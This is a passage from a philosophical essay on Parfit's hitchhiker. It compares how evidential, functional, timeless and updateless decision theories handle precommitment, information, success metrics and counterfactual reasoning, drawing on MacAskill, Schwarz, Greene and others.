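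One reply is that acquiring a trait can be rational even if the trait itself is not. If the driver took only people who believed the earth was flat, that belief would benefit the traveller greatly, but it would still be false. The comparison is imperfect, since we judge beliefs by whether they are true, while EDT judges acts only by how well the agent can expect to do.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives a better reply by separating the standard for judging a choice from the method a person should use to choose. Checkmate decides who wins a game of chess, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill suggests judging acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own expected utility. On this view, the right character to have in the desert is one that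 would lead the hitchhiker to pay, even though the right act in town is to refuse. MacAskill favours the causal version of this view, but a follower of EDT can give the same reply.

This is close to what Parfit said in 1984 and has the same drawback. The traveller can't acquire the right character just by deciding to, so if nobody is selling contracts, knowing which character she needs doesn't help her.

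### Paying not to know

Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument starts from the common view in economics that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, because she can ignore any information she expects to mislead her.

The traveller who fainted and woke in the dark is a counterexample if she follows EDT. If the lights come on before she chooses, she will refuse to pay, though she would have paid in the dark, and the driver has probably foreseen this. She would therefore spend up to $979,010 to keep the lights off until she has chosen.

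Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, discuss a similar case in which experimenters will tell an agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. She knows that if she finds out, she will take both boxes whatever the answer is, so under EDT she should pay. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this is very damaging, because paying stops her later self from doing something she now considers a mistake. In the desert, darkness has the same effect as the contract and is worth the same amount, so the argument from information adds little to the argument from precommitment.

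They think EDT does worse when ignorance brings no such benefit. In their example, captors toss a coin to decide whether to free John (heads) or torture him (tails). John then watches a light in two rounds, and his memory is erased after the first. In each round, the light is 90% likely to be green if the coin landed heads and 90% likely to be red if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, however the coin landed. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

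John now sees red. If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90%. If he pays, he may be in the second round of a green-then-red sequence, where torture is only 50% likely. His overall probability of torture if he pays is therefore between 50% and 90%, so EDT recommends paying. But paying can't change how the coin landed, and he has no later choice that it could improve.

Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their verdict depends on a disputed view of how people should weigh evidence when they may have lost their memory. Even if they are right, John's mistake in paying for a less informative light is different from that of the traveller, who pays for darkness because it changes what she will do.

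The economists' rule also has exceptions when other people respond to what someone knows. If a card player's opponents know that she has seen their hands, they may refuse to bet against her. The information harms her because of how others expect her to use it, and the traveller loses for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the light would not harm a follower of FDT, since she would pay whether it was on or off.

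### Who ends up better off

Yudkowsky and Soares's third argument, which they think gives the other two their force, is that followers of FDT nearly always reach town and followers of EDT almost never do. "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents," they write. They ask which theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow.

MacAskill answers that this depends on what the world is like and what you know about it. By the same reasoning, a parent who cares only about their daughter's life and money, and who already knows she is safe in town, should hope she keeps her $1,000.

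MacAskill's main objection to FDT is that it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. By this principle, if an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings the most. The traveller in town knows that she is alive and that paying costs $1,000, so she should refuse. Updateful EDT satisfies the principle whenever every act has nonzero probability, because conditioning on an act can't change what the agent is already certain of.

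In MacAskill's illustration, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times predicted that she would take the right-hand box, and so put the bomb in the left. Under EDT and CDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take the left-hand box, provided the predictor was predicting what she would do on seeing the bomb, because people with that policy almost never find a bomb and so almost always save $100.

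The bomb case is the desert case with the stakes reversed. In both, the better policy includes an act that the agent knows will make her worse off. The traveller who follows that policy loses $1,000, while the agent in the bomb case dies, which may be why paying the driver seems sensible and taking the bomb seems mad. Anyone who rejects Guaranteed Payoffs because of the desert case has to explain what is wrong with applying it to the bomb.

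One defence of FDT's verdict is to judge a policy by the probabilities that describe how people come to face the problem. Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, argued for this by measuring expected utility with the prior. MacAskill objects that someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has learned that she now prefers hummus, would then have to choose avocado. A reply beneath the essay points out that the best policy by the old probabilities is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. An updateless agent can respond to evidence, so the sandwich case is not a counterexample, but the bomb case still is for anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs.

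In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz questions whether followers of FDT do better. He imagines somebody who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. According to FDT, he should refuse because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but he is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. Likewise, the traveller in town can't choose whether the driver rescues her. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

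Among travellers who reach town, those who pay do worse than those who refuse, but among all travellers who meet the driver, payers do far better on average. Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count how an agent's dispositions affect the choices she gets to face, as an engineer would when designing an agent. But he says FDT might lose even then, because somebody could set out to punish people who follow it.

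Greene defends judging theories by their success, and compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a treatment. If an experiment varies only the act in town, agents who refuse end up $1,000 richer than agents who pay. If it varies the theory that agents follow before the driver makes her prediction, theories that recommend paying do better. Greene finds it odd that rationality should be a handicap among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. He rules out tests in which someone punishes people for following a theory, just as nobody would reject a flu treatment because a poisoner had killed the patients who took it. The driver doesn't do this, because she rescues anyone she expects to pay, whatever their reason for paying.

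A follower of EDT can accept that success matters but measure it differently. Greene, drawing on the philosopher Arif Ahmed, describes an experiment that measures the average return from each act while holding fixed only what the act gives no evidence about. When the box is opaque, the act is evidence about the prediction, so the prediction can vary, and those who take one box end up richer. In town, the traveller already knows that the driver has rescued her, so her rescue is held fixed and refusing to pay gives the better return. By this measure, a follower of EDT can tell a follower of CDT that two-boxers end up poor and still refuse to pay the driver. Greene thinks EDT's success in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate the theory, because that success doesn't extend to the transparent version.

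In 2026 philosophers still disagreed about how to measure a decision theory's success. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes a metric based on imposing one theory on a whole population. This metric would presumably favour paying if the population included the travellers left in the desert. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, objects that each theory does best by its own measure, so success can't decide between them.

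Bentham's Bulldog also gives a grimmer version of the desert case. Everyone is asleep, and a predictor wakes you only if she predicts that you will cut off your own leg 30 years later. Once you are awake, cutting off your leg seems pointless, even though you probably woke because you are the sort of person who would do it. The example is effective because losing a leg is so bad. But if you value being alive more than your leg, the argument for paying the driver applies here too.

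### A different traveller, or a different word

Schwarz suggests that we could also design agents to do well in such cases by changing what they care about. Suppose the traveller would feel guilty about cheating the driver, and would give $1,001 to avoid the guilt. Under EDT, she then pays in town, so the driver rescues her. Schwarz's examples are a blackmail victim too proud to give in and a prisoner who cares about her twin. He thinks evolution could have given people such feelings instead of a different theory of choice.

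This suggests that real people who followed EDT would rarely be left in the desert, because most people care about more than their lives and their money. It doesn't answer the original problem, which stipulates that the traveller cares only about those two things.

All sides can agree that it is better to be someone who pays, that the contract is worth buying, and that a traveller who reaches town is richer if she refuses. Perhaps they disagree only about whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that comes from a character worth having. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) recommends treating the payment as cooperation with one's past self, and keeping this separate from decision theory. It also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the disagreement to different ideas of what decision theory is for and what words like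 "right" mean.

One reader objected to the post, arguing that the meaning of "rational" is worth arguing about because it is part of the question of what we should do. The reader didn't want to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational while a better account of rationality might still be found. New terminology also can't settle the practical question of whether to withdraw the money, which a traveller at the cash machine still has to decide after accepting every fact on the list.

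### Theories that pay

Several theories tell her to withdraw it, and comparing them helps to show what makes EDT refuse.

| Theory | Does she condition on being in town? | What she supposes when considering refusal | Choice in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, usual form | Yes | She learns that she refuses | Refuses |
| Updateless EDT | No | She learns that her policy is to refuse | Pays |
| Timeless decision theory, without updatelessness | Yes | Her procedure had produced "refuse" | Pays |
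| FDT | No | Her procedure produced "refuse" | Pays |

Updateless EDT still judges options by their value as news, but it compares policies using the probabilities the traveller had before she knew where she was. By those probabilities, a policy of paying is better news than a policy of refusing, so she pays when she gets to town.

Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. According to the Arbital entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, its followers pay even without the updateless feature. In town, the traveller asks what would have happened if her procedure had led her to refuse there, and concludes that she would have died in the desert, even though she knows she is alive. Similarly, if you are dry under an umbrella, you can judge that you would have been wet if you had left it at home. If you instead condition on having left it at home, while still taking it as given that you are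 dry, you may conclude that it isn't raining.

Updating alone doesn't explain the refusal, since a follower of timeless decision theory updates and still pays. Judging options by conditional probability doesn't explain it alone either, since updateless EDT does this and also pays. EDT refuses because it does both. Updating makes the traveller's survival certain, and conditioning on refusal can't make it uncertain again.

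Under FDT, the agent uses an observation to identify which output of her procedure to vary. In town, she varies what her procedure does when given the information "town", and lets the driver's prediction vary with it. She gets the same figures as in the comparison of policies, but uses them after she has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this looks strange in the transparent Newcomb problem, where their agent sees a full box but, when she imagines taking both boxes, imagines that it is probably empty.

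In another of their cases, the same combination makes EDT pay when it shouldn't. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay.

Once she has the letter, EDT recommends paying, since paying is proof that she has no termites. But her policy doesn't affect whether she has them. If her policy is to pay, she gets the letter and loses $1,000 whenever her house is sound, a loss she would avoid with a policy of refusing. Updateless EDT therefore recommends refusing, assuming that her policy is no evidence about termites. Guaranteed Payoffs can't be used to defend updateful EDT here, because when she chooses, she doesn't know whether her house is infested.

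### What the repairs cost

An updateless agent needs a standpoint from which to compare policies, and there is no agreement about which one to use. Imagine a second driver, as common in the desert as the first and equally accurate, who gives free lifts only to people who would refuse to pay the first driver. Before the traveller knows which of them she will meet, the two policies towards the first driver are worth:

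- Pay: ½ × (−$10,990) + ½ × (−$990,000) = −$500,495
- Refuse: ½ × (−$990,000) + ½ × (−$10,000) = −$500,000

From this standpoint, refusing is better by $495. After she meets the first driver, but before she knows whether he will take her, paying is better by $979,010. Being updateless doesn't determine which of these moments she should evaluate her options from.

Greene finds similar difficulties in earlier theories. David Gauthier held that a person should carry out a plan if adopting it at some earlier time maximised expected utility, but did not specify the time. Edward McClennen chose the time when the person actually makes a resolution, so his theory doesn't help anyone who didn't foresee the problem. Christopher Meacham used the agent's initial probabilities, before she had any evidence. Greene doubts that these are definite enough to use, since it is hard to say what probability an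 agent with no evidence should assign to living before or after a given prediction.

Updateless EDT also treats every correlation as a reason, as EDT does. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who checks only for a gene correlated with taking both boxes. Updateless EDT recommends taking one box, because that policy is evidence of not having the gene. FDT is meant to ignore such correlations. This difference makes updateless EDT simpler to apply in the desert. If the driver's method is accurate enough, it recommends that the traveller pay, whether the driver reads her face or goes by her home town.

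FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor makes the prediction. MacAskill points out that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor isn't running the agent's decision procedure, so FDT would apparently treat the prediction as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. A driver who reads faces is easier for FDT to handle. On Arbital's account, the traveller's decision procedure determines both what she does in town and what she knows in the desert about what she will do, and that knowledge shows in her face.

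Supposing that a procedure had a different output raises a deeper difficulty. If the procedure is a mathematical function, this is like supposing that a correct sum had a different answer. Schwarz says we have no good models for such suppositions. They raise the same problem as the infallible driver's impossible situations, since in ordinary mathematics anything would follow from them. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same procedure. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer might be computing something different, or it might just use the sign to mean "positive".

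Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfying account of this kind of reasoning but regard the problem as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and ordinary people can think about how others' predictions depend on what they do. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that the agent is the kind of person who makes a certain choice, which is simpler and involves no mathematical impossibility. The traveller would then ask what would have happened if she had been the kind of person who refuses. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) accepts that FDT may be underdefined and sketches a version intended to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections. It also argues that decision theory starts to become game theory once a predictor considers what someone would do in a situation that may never arise. This would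 explain why these theories can look irrational in the rare case where the situation does arise.
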